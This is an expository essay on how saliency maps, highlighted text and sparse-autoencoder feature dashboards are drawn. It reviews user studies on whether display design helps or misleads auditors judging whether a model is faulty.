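Researchers can study display design without running a whole audit by drawing one saliency map in several ways and comparing how people respond. This comes closer to the chartjunk question than comparing attribution methods does, since the scores stay the same and only the drawing changes. Only two of the 68 studies that Müller reviewed varied the drawing, and the effect seemed small.

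### One grid of scores, drawn in two ways

Suppose an attribution method gives nine neighbouring patches of a photograph the scores below. A designer could map them to brightness on a scale that ends at 100 or one that ends at 20.

| Row of patches | Scores | Brightness, scale 0 to 100 | Brightness, scale 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 10, 0 | 2%, 10%, 0% | 10%, 50%, 0% |
| Middle | 12, 100, 16 | 12%, 100%, 16% | 60%, 100%, 80% |
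| Bottom | 0, 14, 4 | 0%, 14%, 4% | 0%, 70%, 20% |

In the first drawing, an auditor sees one bright patch and would probably conclude that the model relies on a single spot. In the second, the patches above, below and on either side are also bright, so the model seems to use a cross-shaped area. Ending the scale at 20 is a form of clipping that makes a score of 100 look only a little stronger than a score of 16.

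The designer also chooses the colours. A popular scale called jet runs from blue through green to red. In the second drawing, jet would make the 50% patch green, the 80% patch orange and the centre dark red, so gradual differences in score would look like separate categories.

The map's opacity sets how much of the photograph shows through. At an opacity of 0.4, each pixel on the screen is 40% map and 60% photograph. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the highest score (255) over a dark part of the photograph (50) comes out at 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 50 = 132. A much lower score (100) over a bright part (200) comes out at 160, so the weaker score looks brighter. A designer can also set the opacity from the scores. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) uses the scores as a "soft" window over the image, so the photograph shows most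 clearly where they are high.

Smoothing blends neighbouring scores. If the program replaces each score with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, the centre drops from 100 to about 18. With zeros filled in around the grid's edge, the top left patch rises from 2 to about 14. The centre originally scored fifty times as much as that corner, but after smoothing the two look almost alike.

Colour scale and opacity are encoding choices, while clipping and smoothing are processing, though all four settings may appear in the same menu.

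### Recommendations for drawing attributions

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, start from Tufte's principle that a graphic should show numbers in their true proportions. A pixel with twice the score should look twice as bright, and positive and negative scores should have different colours. They add that this principle matters mainly for images, because a tool that explains a text model can give each word's score as a number.

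But a strictly proportional scale hides most of the data. In the map for a photograph of a fireboat, a viewer could see roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, a viewer would have needed to see around 150,000 pixels to cover 80% of the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend clipping the top scores. In the fireboat picture, the brightest pixel scored 25 times as much as the faintest one they wanted to show. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile reduced that ratio to 5, which raised the faint pixel's brightness from about 10 out of 255, indistinguishable from black, to about 50.

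They also suggest two clean-up steps from image processing. "Closing" fills small holes in a highlighted region, and "opening" removes small stray specks. They admit that a model might rely on a texture that looks like noise, so they advise making the clean-up a separate setting. An auditor has good reason to switch it off, because opening could remove the highlight on a small watermark.

A coloured overlay should sit on a greyscale copy of the photograph, so the overlay's colours don't clash with the photograph's. Better still, the tool can outline the most important regions and leave the rest of the picture clear. Labels should give the class the map explains, the model's score for that class, and whether the colours separate positive from negative attributions.

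Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare drawings of the same attributions for a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the five judged each image. On 87 images, they preferred the unclipped map to the clipped one by about two to one, the opposite of what the advice on clipping would suggest. The clipped maps capped scores at the 95th percentile and removed those below the 30th, which the researchers thought was probably too aggressive. The unclipped maps missed important features more often but highlighted fewer features that the doctors considered irrelevant. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to clipped maps, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more features.

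The study measured only which drawing the doctors liked. Whether it improved their diagnoses was, according to the paper, outside its scope. The doctors' main complaint about clipping may be a reason to use it in an audit. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the eye photograph, which has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that some makes of camera had been used more often for certain kinds of case, and that the model had learned to use the notch as a clue. An auditor would want to see that highlight, even though it is irrelevant to a doctor making a diagnosis.

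### Judging whether a map fits an object

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on how people see different drawings of a saliency map. They recruited 90 people, most of whom had no background in AI as far as the researchers knew. Thirty saw heatmaps, 30 saw contour lines, and 30 saw masks, which hide everything below a cutoff score. All the maps came from Grad-CAM.

Each person did 60 trials. In each trial, they saw a photograph with one object outlined and nine drawings of the same saliency map, each with a different setting. For masks, the setting was the cutoff. For contours, it was the score where the lowest of five levels began. For heatmaps, it was the two scores where the colour scale started and ended. People selected every drawing they thought faithfully captured the object, which could be all nine or none.

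To measure the fit independently of anyone's opinion, Zhao and colleagues used intersection-over-union, or IoU. They counted a pixel as highlighted if its score was above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in the map. Then they divided two areas:

IoU = area in both the object and the highlight ÷ area in either of them

IoU is the area the object and the highlight share, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. If the object covers 4 squares of a grid and the highlight covers those 4 plus 12 others, IoU is 4/16 = 0.25. If the object covers 16 squares and the highlight covers only 4 of them, IoU is also 0.25, although the first highlight is far too large and the second far too small. Each person saw 20 maps that covered too much, 20 that covered too little and 20 that partly overlapped the object.

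The table shows how many of the nine drawings people accepted. The slope is the predicted increase as IoU goes from 0 to 1.

| Drawing | Slope | Accepted when the map covered too much |
|---|---|---|
| Contours | 8.5 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 8.0 | 3.90 |
| Mask | 4.4 | 2.63 |

The researchers chose maps in a way that kept IoU below 0.5, so a smaller increase is more realistic. For an increase of 0.2, the model predicts that people accept about 1.7 more contour drawings, 1.6 more heatmaps or 0.9 more masks.

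The type of drawing had no significant main effect, but it interacted significantly with IoU (p = .0009) and with the kind of misfit, such as covering too much or too little (p < .0003). People responded similarly to all three types when the map fitted badly, but accepted more heatmaps and contours than masks as the fit improved. This is probably because a heatmap lets people discount faint areas. For one map of a polar bear, a person accepted six heatmaps, apparently ignoring the dimmer regions around the animal. Another accepted only three masks of the same map, perhaps because they split the bear in two.

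The counts are hard to compare across the three types because the nine settings were not equivalent. A mask with a cutoff of 0.95 hides nearly the whole photograph, while a heatmap whose colours start at a high score still shows all of it. People may have accepted fewer masks partly because more of the masks they saw were extreme.

Heatmaps and contours did not differ significantly. People rated contours as more mentally demanding (5.6, versus 4.97 for heatmaps), but the margins of error overlap, so this is a weak reason to prefer heatmaps.

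### Why agreement is not accuracy

People accepted more maps that covered too much (3.59 drawings on average) than maps that covered too little (2.41). Their tolerance for excess coverage was strongest with heatmaps and contours. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people accept a poor fit as long as the map covers the object.

That tolerance could lead an auditor to miss a fault in the model. By the researchers' definition, at least three quarters of the highlighted area in these maps lies outside the object. A model that recognises beagles partly by the canyon behind them would be expected to produce such a map, but an auditor might accept it because the dog is inside the highlight.

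The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because it included no faulty model for people to detect. People judged whether a drawing captured an object, and accepting eight drawings was no more correct than accepting three. A higher count for heatmaps could mean that people read them better or just that they were more lenient.

A second analysis found that the cutoff people liked best depended on what was wrong with the map. They preferred low cutoffs, which enlarge the visible region, when the map covered too little, and high cutoffs, which shrink it, when the map covered too much. This is another reason not to treat agreement as a goal, because a designer could adjust the cutoff for each image until the map appeared to fit. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype with a slider that shows how likely people are to agree with each setting. The slider would help someone prepare a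 teaching figure, but in an audit tool it could hide the misfit that the auditor is looking for.

The researchers also expected the drawing style to matter more for maps with scattered highlights than for simple ones, but found no such interaction. Participants accepted scattered maps less often overall, especially when the maps covered too much. The researchers warn that AI researchers, who know more about how models behave, might respond differently from these participants.

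### Heatmap or blur

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used a task with right answers. They told online workers that a "robot" had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. In each of 150 trials, people saw an image and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one the robot would choose. Of the 631 people in the final sample, some saw no saliency map, some saw a jet heatmap at an opacity of 0.4, and some saw the photograph with the unimportant parts blurred.

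The blur was meant to fix two problems with the jet colour map. Jet's colours interfere with those of the photograph, and unimportant regions stay visible and can attract attention. The second objection applies the minimalist argument to saliency maps.

The program blurred each pixel by averaging it with the pixels in a square around it. For a score *z* between 0 and 1, the width of the square in pixels was

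*w* = 30 / (1 + e^(20*z* − 10)), rounded up

A score of 0.3 or less gives a blur width of 30, a score of 0.5 gives 15, and a score of 0.7 or more gives 1, which means no blur. Viewers therefore couldn't tell 0.7 from 1.0, and the blurred picture was close to a mask with soft edges. The heatmap showed many more levels.

The two drawings still had very similar effects. When the robot was wrong, both improved people's predictions by the same amount (0.43 in log-odds, the scale of the statistical model). When it was right, both made predictions worse, by 0.49 for blur and 0.62 for jet. The standard errors were 0.08, so jet may do slightly more harm, but Yang and colleagues found no significant difference. Because about 200 people saw each version, this null result deserves more weight than one from a study of 20 students.

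The experiment also shows what kind of help the explanations gave. Without any, people mostly assumed that the robot would choose the category they would have chosen themselves. The researchers compared them with people who saw maps together with helpful example images. If a correctly predicted mistake counts as a hit, and a wrongly predicted mistake as a false alarm, their averages give these figures:

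| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.33 | 0.15 | about 0.60 | about 0.75 |
| Maps and examples | 0.44 | 0.21 | about 0.65 | about 0.48 |

The explanations made people much more likely to expect a mistake, but barely better at predicting when one would happen. Their overall score still rose from 49.8% to 55.0% because the robot was wrong in two thirds of the trials. In an audit where faults are rare, the same increased tendency to expect mistakes would mostly produce false alarms.

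### Coloured maps for spinal fractures

*Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) tested both colour and level of detail with doctors. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked at 18 X-rays, each with a Grad-CAM map and an AI verdict, and decided whether a vertebra was fractured.

One group of doctors saw the traditional red-blue scale, in which colour shows only how important a pixel is. The other group saw "semantic" colours, in which the whole map was red if the AI had detected a fracture and blue if it had not, with stronger colour for more important pixels. A physician had suggested this scheme in an earlier study, expecting it to make the AI's finding clearer. Every doctor saw nine fine-grained maps and nine coarse ones.

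The table gives the differences in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points:

| Doctors | Fine maps better than coarse by | Traditional colours better than semantic by |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Up to five years' experience | 1.3 (not significant) | 9.7 |
| More than five years' experience | 6.9 | 4.1 (not significant) |

The level of detail seemed to matter to experienced doctors, while colour seemed to matter to less experienced ones. Famiglini and colleagues suggest that experts can connect a precise highlight with the anatomy they know, and that doctors in general do better with familiar colours.

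Neither comparison isolates the effect of how the map is drawn, because the fine maps came from an earlier layer of the network than the coarse ones and so contained different scores. In one X-ray of a rare fracture, the fine map marked a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra. The coarse map mainly marked a part of the bone that this fracture doesn't involve, which different colours wouldn't have corrected.

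The colour comparison has a different flaw. Doctors who saw traditional colours got the AI's verdict in writing, but those who saw semantic colours had to infer it from the map. The written verdict may have caused some or all of the traditional colours' advantage.

The results also look more certain than a sample of 16 doctors can justify. The researchers resampled the doctors' scores to create larger samples of 100, which tends to make chance differences look reliable. For the overall comparison of fine and coarse maps, the measured difference of 4.1 points falls outside its own 95% confidence interval (4.5 to 5.9). The researchers attribute such cases to sampling variability. An overall difference of 4.9 points is also less than one X-ray in 18. The evidence for a contrast between experienced and inexperienced doctors is weaker still, because a significant result in only one group doesn't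 show that the groups differ. It would be reasonable to test that contrast again with more doctors.

### Studies from 2026

Recent user studies still mostly compare attribution methods. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), each participant saw five heatmaps from each of four methods, named the object from the heatmap and a masked image, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanations. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of artworks and then ranked saliency maps from seven methods. Changing the method changes the attribution scores, so neither study can isolate the effect of how a map is drawn.

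Other work checks or improves the drawing without testing it on people. The AI-image detector in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applies a background cutoff at the 80th percentile before it displays a heatmap. The researchers ran the display code on 368 images with reference masks. The displayed maps located the marked regions about as well as the benchmarked version, scoring 0.475 against 0.489 on a measure of precision, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Other developers could copy this useful check, but it doesn't show whether a person would read the displayed map correctly.

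*Raising the Ceiling* (2026) deals with maps of where people look in a picture, but its colour scale could also suit saliency maps. Many tools stretch the colours to fit each image, so a map with a peak of 0.09 can look as intense as one with a peak of 0.9. An auditor who compares two hundred maps could easily be misled by this. The paper instead uses one fixed scale for every image:

*f*(*d*) = *L*(1 − e^(−*d*/*L*)), with *L* = 20

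The scale rises almost in proportion at first and then levels off towards 20. For the grid of nine patches, a score of 16 would appear at 55% of full strength and a score of 100 at 99%. A hard cap at 20 showed them at 80% and 100%, so the fixed curve keeps more of the difference between them while still making the weaker patches visible. However, very high scores, such as 100 and 200, would look practically identical.

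### Encoding rather than ornament

These experiments are better evidence about encoding than about the ornament that Tufte and Holmes argued over. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing encoding alone, because both groups saw drawings of the same scores, although the blur merged many of those scores. The contours and heatmaps in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues also differ mainly in encoding. The masks differ from both in information, because a mask discards every difference between scores on the same side of the cutoff. The ophthalmologists saw clipped maps and outlines, which are products of processing. The semantic colours in the fracture study encoded the AI's verdict as well as the scores, so replacing them with the traditional scale removed information from the map.

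None of the researchers added a border, background texture or icon to a saliency map, or removed one. Blurring the photographs came closest to testing the minimalist argument, because it was meant to remove a distraction, and it brought no measurable benefit. But the blurred parts might have been relevant to the prediction. A purely ornamental background could have a different effect, as the pictures behind bar charts did.

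## Whether attractive displays make auditors too trusting

An attractive display might change what auditors believe about a model without helping them tell a faulty model from a sound one, and tests of memory and reading can't detect this effect. The worry is that people like polished displays and trust what they like, so auditors become less willing to report faults and more faulty models pass. In signal detection terms, the auditors' response criterion would rise while their sensitivity stayed the same.

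The last step of the argument works only if trust in the display turns into trust in the model, and an auditor can have one without the other. If a saliency map shows red on the rails under a train, an auditor who believes the map should be more willing to report the model.

### What a little extra trust would cost

The invented auditor from the red-border example can show how much is at stake. With 10 faults in 1,000 displays, suppose a polished style makes this auditor more trusting instead of more suspicious:

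| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| d-prime | about 2.1 | about 2.1 |
| *c* | about 0.2 | about 0.6 |
| Faults missed | 2 | about 3 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 50 |

With the polished style, the auditor misses 1.2 more faults and raises 49.5 fewer false alarms, which is half as many. The style therefore does harm overall only if a missed fault is more than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm. It probably is when the fault could hurt people and a false alarm takes up an hour of a colleague's time.

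A team could easily mistake this change for an improvement if it judged the new display by the share of the auditor's flags that were correct, which would rise from about 7% to about 12%.

### Whether people trust charts they find beautiful

The best evidence that attractive displays make auditors too trusting comes from *Fooled by beautiful data* (Lin and Thornton, 2021). Three studies used graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, and in all three, people trusted the more beautiful graphs more. This could be because careful people make both better and prettier graphs, so a fourth study varied how beautiful the graphs were and how misleading they were. Beauty affected how much people trusted the graphs, but misleadingness did not. An auditor who behaved like this would have very little sensitivity and a criterion that depended on the styling.

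Other experiments suggest that any single design choice has a small effect. In *Subjective visualization experiences* (2023), 86 people rated eight charts each. Colour raised ratings of trustworthiness by only 0.1 to 0.2 of a point compared with grey, while citing a source raised them by more than half a point. Interviews in *Trustworthy by Design* (2025) also suggest that sources matter, although a source that people think is biased can reduce their trust. A university's logo on a feature dashboard might therefore increase an auditor's trust more than any choice of colours would.

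Polish can also mean more detail, and the evidence on how detail affects trust is mixed. *Vistrust* (2023) reports that people trusted the underlying data less as charts became more complex. This was clear for line charts, which people liked, but complexity made little difference for bar charts, which they didn't like. *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust in the data stayed stable as complexity increased, while trust in the design fell, rose, fell again and rose again. It's hard to draw a rule for designers from these results, except that they shouldn't assume a richer display always increases trust.

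### When plain charts look more honest

Playful decoration can make a chart's message less credible, contrary to what the argument predicts. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues asked 148 people to rate the credibility of various bar charts' messages from 1 to 7. Plain charts averaged 5.04, charts with bars made from realistic images 4.88, and cartoon charts with hand-drawn lettering 3.76.

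The cartoon charts differed from the plain ones in several ways, so a second experiment tried to separate the effects of these differences. Another 160 people ranked six versions of the same chart by credibility, for each of four topics. Hand-drawn lettering moved a chart down by about 2.75 places on average, and cartoon bars moved it down by about one. Colour moved it up by about one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The paper's abstract lists bars made from images among the features that raised credibility, which contradicts the second experiment, where people ranked plain bars higher.

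Song and colleagues suggest that people trust plain charts more because decades of standard software settings have taught them to associate muted colours and ordinary typefaces with science, not because plain charts are neutral. They call this a "default-style ethos". One participant trusted a plain chart because it seemed "more focused on the facts than the design", although all the charts in each comparison showed the same facts.

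Interviews at MIT suggest something similar. According to Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data*, people suspected that charts that looked too beautiful were advertising, while charts in Microsoft Word's default style seemed honest but amateurish. But some of Song and colleagues' participants took a professional finish as a sign of effort, and 22 of the 160 ranked plain charts as the least credible.

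If auditors react like Song and colleagues' participants, a cartoon on a feature dashboard would make them wary, while they would tend to trust a clean heatmap in a standard typeface. This reverses the usual concern about chartjunk, that decoration misleads people. Tufte's advice to avoid decoration would then do nothing to prevent misplaced trust and might even encourage it. Ranking six styles side by side draws people's attention to style, however, and an auditor who sees the same style all day may stop noticing it.

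Decoration can also make people more suspicious of a chart's subject, as in Holmes's drawing of campaign spending as a monster. So there is no general reason to expect decoration to make auditors lenient.

### From trusting the display to trusting the model

People sometimes transfer their feelings about a chart to its subject. In *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (2022), participants rated how much they trusted two companies, one of which presented its data in a scatterplot that was harder to read. They trusted that company slightly less, at 3.68 compared with 3.89, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. An auditor might likewise trust a model more because its display is clear.

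The closest test with an actual model is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. The paper's model predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

Eighty-three people predicted whether each of eight candidates would pass. The smallest dashboard showed the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A larger dashboard added accuracy figures. The fullest also included histograms of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

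People with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than people with the smallest dashboard did (25.3 against 16.8 on the trust scale). Of the 28 people with the smallest dashboard, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the other two groups, and nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing. The dashboards significantly affected how fair people thought the model was across races, but not their ratings of gender bias, bias in general or ethics.

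This is good evidence that a display can lead people to trust a bad model, but weaker evidence about decoration. The extra panels contained accurate data, so Tufte's data-ink ratio gives no reason to remove them. Some also misled by omission. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The researchers left the effect of aesthetic appeal for later work.

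Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that a good display can reduce trust in a biased model. In studies with 818 non-experts in all, they compared displays from five tools, including SHAP, that explained a model's loan decisions. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. People detected bias more accurately when displays stated each column's effect than when they had to infer it. Simpler displays also made people see more bias, even when they understood the model no better.

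That last result might just mean that participants became more suspicious, since they saw more bias without understanding more. But their trust did respond to the model itself. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 of a standard deviation. Changing only the display, so that people saw less bias in an equally biased model, raised it by 0.19. The display change therefore raised trust a bit under half as much as a real improvement did, and someone who looked only at the trust ratings couldn't tell which change had caused the increase.

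The two papers are compatible. Clear displays of relevant evidence reduced people's trust in a biased model, and irrelevant evidence increased it. For the lender's model, this is a reason to print the postcode's +0.14 beside its bar and to leave out a panel on the number of applicants in its training data.

### Agreeing with a model that is wrong

Ratings of trust don't always predict people's decisions, so it helps to study the decisions directly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a saliency map. About half the participants judged everyday objects and animals, and the others judged dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart.

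If rejecting a wrong label counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, the results for ordinary dog photographs give these figures:

| Display | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | d-prime | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 39.5% | 22.2% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 32.5% | 21.0% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Salient-object map | 46.2% | 28.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |

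Grad-CAM made people slightly more willing to accept a label and hardly changed how well they told right labels from wrong ones. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that do most to raise the network's confidence, made people more willing to accept labels and worse at telling which were right. The effect was most serious when the network was wrong but very confident. People rejected 26% of those labels without a map, 20% with Grad-CAM and 15% with Extremal Perturbation.

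The salient-object map is the most interesting for the question of style. A separate program makes it by finding the most eye-catching object in a photograph, without using the network under study, so the map couldn't inform people about that network. D-prime didn't change, but people rejected more labels, both right and wrong, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the heatmaps. If they are right, an ugly map made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The worry about attractive displays is the reverse, that they make people more trusting without improving their judgment.

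This is limited evidence, because each display had only 30 to 35 users in the dog experiment and the differences in *c* are small. Across all the dog pictures, people with Extremal Perturbation were significantly less accurate than people without a map, but people with Grad-CAM were not. With everyday objects, people accepted between 62% and 64% of labels whichever display they saw. Grad-CAM may have helped a little there, since d-prime was about 1.47 with it and 1.34 without a map.

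The contrast between dogs and everyday objects makes sense. People who know what a bucket looks like can reject the label "teapot" without a heatmap. If they can't tell two dog breeds apart, they have little to go on except the network's confidence and a heatmap that covers the dog. Auditors will often have just as little to go on, especially when they judge a feature inside a model, which they can't check against their own knowledge.

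Nguyen and colleagues also tested adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network fail, and the network got all of them wrong. With the dog breeds, any explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes, probably because the heatmaps highlighted a broad region of the dog's body rather than a feature that identifies the breed.

Other studies have found both benefits and harms. Nguyen and colleagues cite a language-task experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Müller mentions a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which maps helped with some images and did harm with others. Professional experience may not offer much protection, since practitioners in earlier work cited by Kaufman and colleagues over-trusted visualisations and dismissed suspicious results.

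### Maps that look right whatever the model has learned

People can also trust a map because it highlights what they would look at themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

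Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model. A crisp outline of a bird might reassure an auditor, even though a network with random weights would have produced nearly the same picture.

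In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

After several layers of randomisation, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. A drawing that shows only the strength of each score would hide most of this change. Using one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones would give an auditor a chance to notice it, if they had the original map for comparison.

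Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. For example, a picture of one digit on a black background contains little besides the digit for a map to highlight. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method because of the test, but it doesn't make a convincing map safer to trust on sight. An auditor still can't tell from a neat outline whether the network used what is outlined.

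Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, directly tested how people judge such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. In one set, the caption always named the object, so a network could learn to rely on the caption and ignore the picture. In another, the captions were random. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If it still did well, it was using the picture.

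Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps from one of these networks. In each of six tasks, they saw four images with their maps, rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. They gave the higher rating to the one that mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For one network that relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, people thought the caption mattered more.

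People were "very confident" roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether the maps caused this confidence. But a manager couldn't find the wrong verdicts in such an audit by looking for the ones people were unsure about.

### Preference is a poor guide to performance

Designers often choose between displays by asking people which they like. Müller warns that this can go wrong with explanations, because people often rate them highly without performing any better, and the method they rate best may not help them most. Saliency maps have often increased people's trust in an AI without improving their decisions when using it. The doctors also preferred rainbow colours for arteries, even though these were less effective.

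How closely a map covers the object, which seems a more objective standard than taste, also predicts performance poorly. Nguyen and colleagues scored each map by how closely it matched a hand-drawn box around the object, and compared the scores with how accurately people judged the labels. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM and everyday objects, and the others were close to zero.

In part of the experiment, people who saw the three most similar training images with the same label judged everyday objects more accurately (76.1%) than people who saw Grad-CAM maps (72.6%). In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy was 76.7% with the examples and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. But across all the dog pictures, laypeople were less accurate with the examples than with no explanation, because the network often confused breeds that look almost identical. A display that helps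 auditors with one kind of model could therefore make them too trusting with another, and asking auditors which display they prefer wouldn't reveal the problem.

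## Displays for auditing language models

Most of the saliency-map experiments used photographs, but auditors of language models mainly look at text. They see words highlighted by importance, dashboards for single features, and attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one output. Since 2025 they have also been able to read descriptions, written by an AI model, of what another model is doing internally.

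### Highlighted words

In a highlighted text, a stronger colour means that a word contributed more to the model's output. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read it that way. Fifty online workers each saw 150 sentences from customer reviews, with the words shaded in red. They rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The researchers assigned the shading at random, so only the colour carried information about a word's score.

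The colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but irrelevant properties also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, and they rose slowly over the session. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would matter. An auditor who reasoned like this would play down the kind of odd clue that can reveal a fault.

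Word length probably matters because the coloured box grows with the word. At the same score, "amazing" gets more than twice as much red as "bad", which breaks Tufte's principle of true proportions. The coloured underlines in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* could cause the same problem, because a longer word gets a longer line.

Schuff and colleagues replicated the effects of word length, sentence length and order with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking model. Capitals and a word's grammatical role also had an effect in that experiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects with Wikipedia texts and SHAP values, and found that adjacent words also influence how people read a word's score.

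In a third experiment, 60 new workers saw scores from a real attribution method, drawn as shading, corrected shading or a small bar for each word. The bars, which all had the same space regardless of word length, removed the effect of word length but not most of the other biases. People still judged a word by comparing it with the rest of the sentence, although the researchers had expected the bars' fixed scale to prevent this.

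The corrected shading used the first experiment's results to strengthen the colour of words that people underrate and weaken it for words they overrate. This stopped the ratings from drifting over the session, but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. It also gives words with equal scores different colours, which could mislead an auditor who compares them. So bars seem safer, at least for short texts. But the workers were laypeople who rated how important a word seemed, and did not have to decide whether a model was faulty.

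### A feature dashboard, element by element

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, because the model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then converts that back. As Google PAIR, a research team at Google, explains, training rewards it for an accurate reconstruction and for using few entries. In symbols, it minimises

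‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

where *x* is the original list, *x̂* the reconstruction, *f* the longer list and *S* a penalty that grows as more of *f* becomes active. Each entry in *f* is a feature. Researchers hope that each one has a single meaning, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

The "dashboard" feature in Gemma 2 is entry 20,156 in one such list. An auditor who opens a page like this on Neuronpedia can use these elements:

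| Element | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | An AI model's short guesses at the meaning | Whether the guess holds for other texts |
| Top activations | The texts that activate the feature most | Weaker activations, which may mean something else |
| Top logits | Words that the feature directly makes more or less likely | Effects that pass through later features |
| Activation density | How often the feature is active | Which texts activate it |
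| Similar features | Features that point in nearly the same direction | Whether they do the same job in the model |
| Test box | The response to the auditor's own text | Anything the auditor doesn't think of typing |

Weak activations can be important. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that helps a model recall which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds more strongly to the word "synergy". An auditor who saw only its strongest examples might never connect it with basketball. The paper's dashboards therefore include examples at several strengths between the maximum and zero. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the list of likely words is usually more informative for features in later layers.

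None of these elements shows which texts should activate the feature but don't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by generating new texts meant to activate each feature. Its term "sensitivity" refers to how a feature responds to such texts, not to an auditor's d-prime. Eight features scored over 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability but activated on none of the new texts, although the way the texts began may explain this for three of them. If a feature for fraud had this defect, an auditor could see it stay inactive on a suspicious conversation and wrongly conclude that the model had not registered any fraud.

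### Machine-written labels as titles

The label sits at the top of the page, where a chart would have its title. To produce a label, Neuronpedia shows a language model the feature's top activations and asks what the feature is about. Visitors can vote on the answer or add their own. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the model 24 tokens around each activation peak, the token at the peak, and the ten words that the feature promotes most.

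Since May 2025, another recipe, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, has specified shorter labels without stock phrases such as "phrases related to". Tufte would probably approve, since those words carry no data. But a shorter label can omit useful detail about what a feature responds to. Neuronpedia gives the Gemma feature two labels, "dashboard" and "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". If it responds only to software, an auditor who reads the short label might expect the feature to respond to car dashboards too.

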